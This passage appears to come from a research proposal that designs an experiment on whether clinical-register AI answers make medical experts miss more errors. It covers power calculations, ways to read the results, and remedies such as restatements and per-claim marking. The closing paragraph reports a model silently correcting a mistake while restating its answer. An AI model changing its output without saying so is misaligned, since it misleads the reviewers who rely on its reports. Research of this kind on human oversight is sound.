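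Three groups of 36 make 108 experts, more than twice as many as Chanda and colleagues recruited but close to the 101 radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. If each expert read half of the answers in clinical language and half in plain English, differences between experts would cancel out, and comparing those two registers would take about 38 experts instead of 72 in separate groups. But the changes of style might reveal what the experiment was about, and an expert who has just read a plain answer might read the next clinical one differently.

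The calculation covers only the hit rate. If false alarms stayed at 10%, a fall in hits from 65% to 50% would lower d′ by about 0.39. With 36 experts per group, the chance of detecting that drop in d′ would be roughly 45% to 75%, depending on whether experts who catch more errors also raise more false alarms. So the experiment could show that experts miss more errors in their own register without establishing why.

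Researchers could also tell half of each group that a colleague wrote the answers, but they would need about four times as many experts to detect a 15-percentage-point change in the effect of register.

### How to interpret the results

The main comparison is between clinical language and plain English:

| Result with clinical language | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Fewer hits, about the same false alarms | Supports the hypothesis: experts are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones |
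| Fewer hits and fewer false alarms | Supports the hypothesis, but experts may only be slower to object |
| About the same hits and false alarms | Counts against a large effect |
| More hits, no more false alarms | Contradicts the hypothesis: familiar terms help experts catch errors |

If both groups caught 65% of the errors, the uncertainty around the difference would be about 10 percentage points either way. That would be good evidence against a 15-point fall, but it wouldn't rule out a 5-point fall, which could matter in a hospital that uses thousands of AI answers a day.

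A result of no difference is also more convincing if the experiment could have detected one. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that AI reviewers gave little weight to whether a paper's English sounded native, they repeated the test with instructions to consider style. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native-sounding version nearly seven times as often as the other, so the versions did differ in a way the model could detect. Researchers could similarly ask a separate group of clinicians which version of each answer sounds most like a colleague. If the clinicians can't tell, the rewriting didn't change the register enough.

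If experts miss more errors in clinical prose than in plain English, the legal version helps to explain why. If they miss about as many in legal prose as in clinical prose, formal language is probably responsible, rather than a match with the reader's own register. If they miss more only in clinical prose, matching is a better explanation. But surgeons may find legal prose about a patient so strange that they read it more carefully, so the comparison between clinical prose and plain English matters more.

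### Testing two remedies

Researchers could add two more groups of 36 to test ways to help experts catch errors. Both groups would read the answers in clinical language, and researchers would compare their results with those of the group that read the same answers without help.

One group would see a plain-English restatement below each answer. This might help experts catch errors even if register has no effect, because they would read every claim twice. To check, researchers could give another group a restatement in clinical language instead. If both restatements helped equally, repetition would be the likely reason.

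The other group would mark each claim as right, wrong or uncertain before judging the whole answer, much as the Polish examiners gave separate marks for law and style. Xi and colleagues cite evidence that human reviewers can judge each criterion less well when they consider several at once. They also cite an experiment in which language models found flaws in papers more often when asked to look for errors than when asked for a general review.

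Experts who mark claims one by one could pay less attention to what an answer leaves out, such as a warning. The form should also ask whether anything important is missing, and some of the planted errors should be omissions. Researchers would need to count false alarms too, because experts who have to judge every claim may start objecting to correct ones.

In real use, a model might correct a mistake without saying so when it restates its answer, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the exam answers. An expert who compared the two versions would get a useful warning, but one who read only the restatement could approve the original answer, which would still be wrong.
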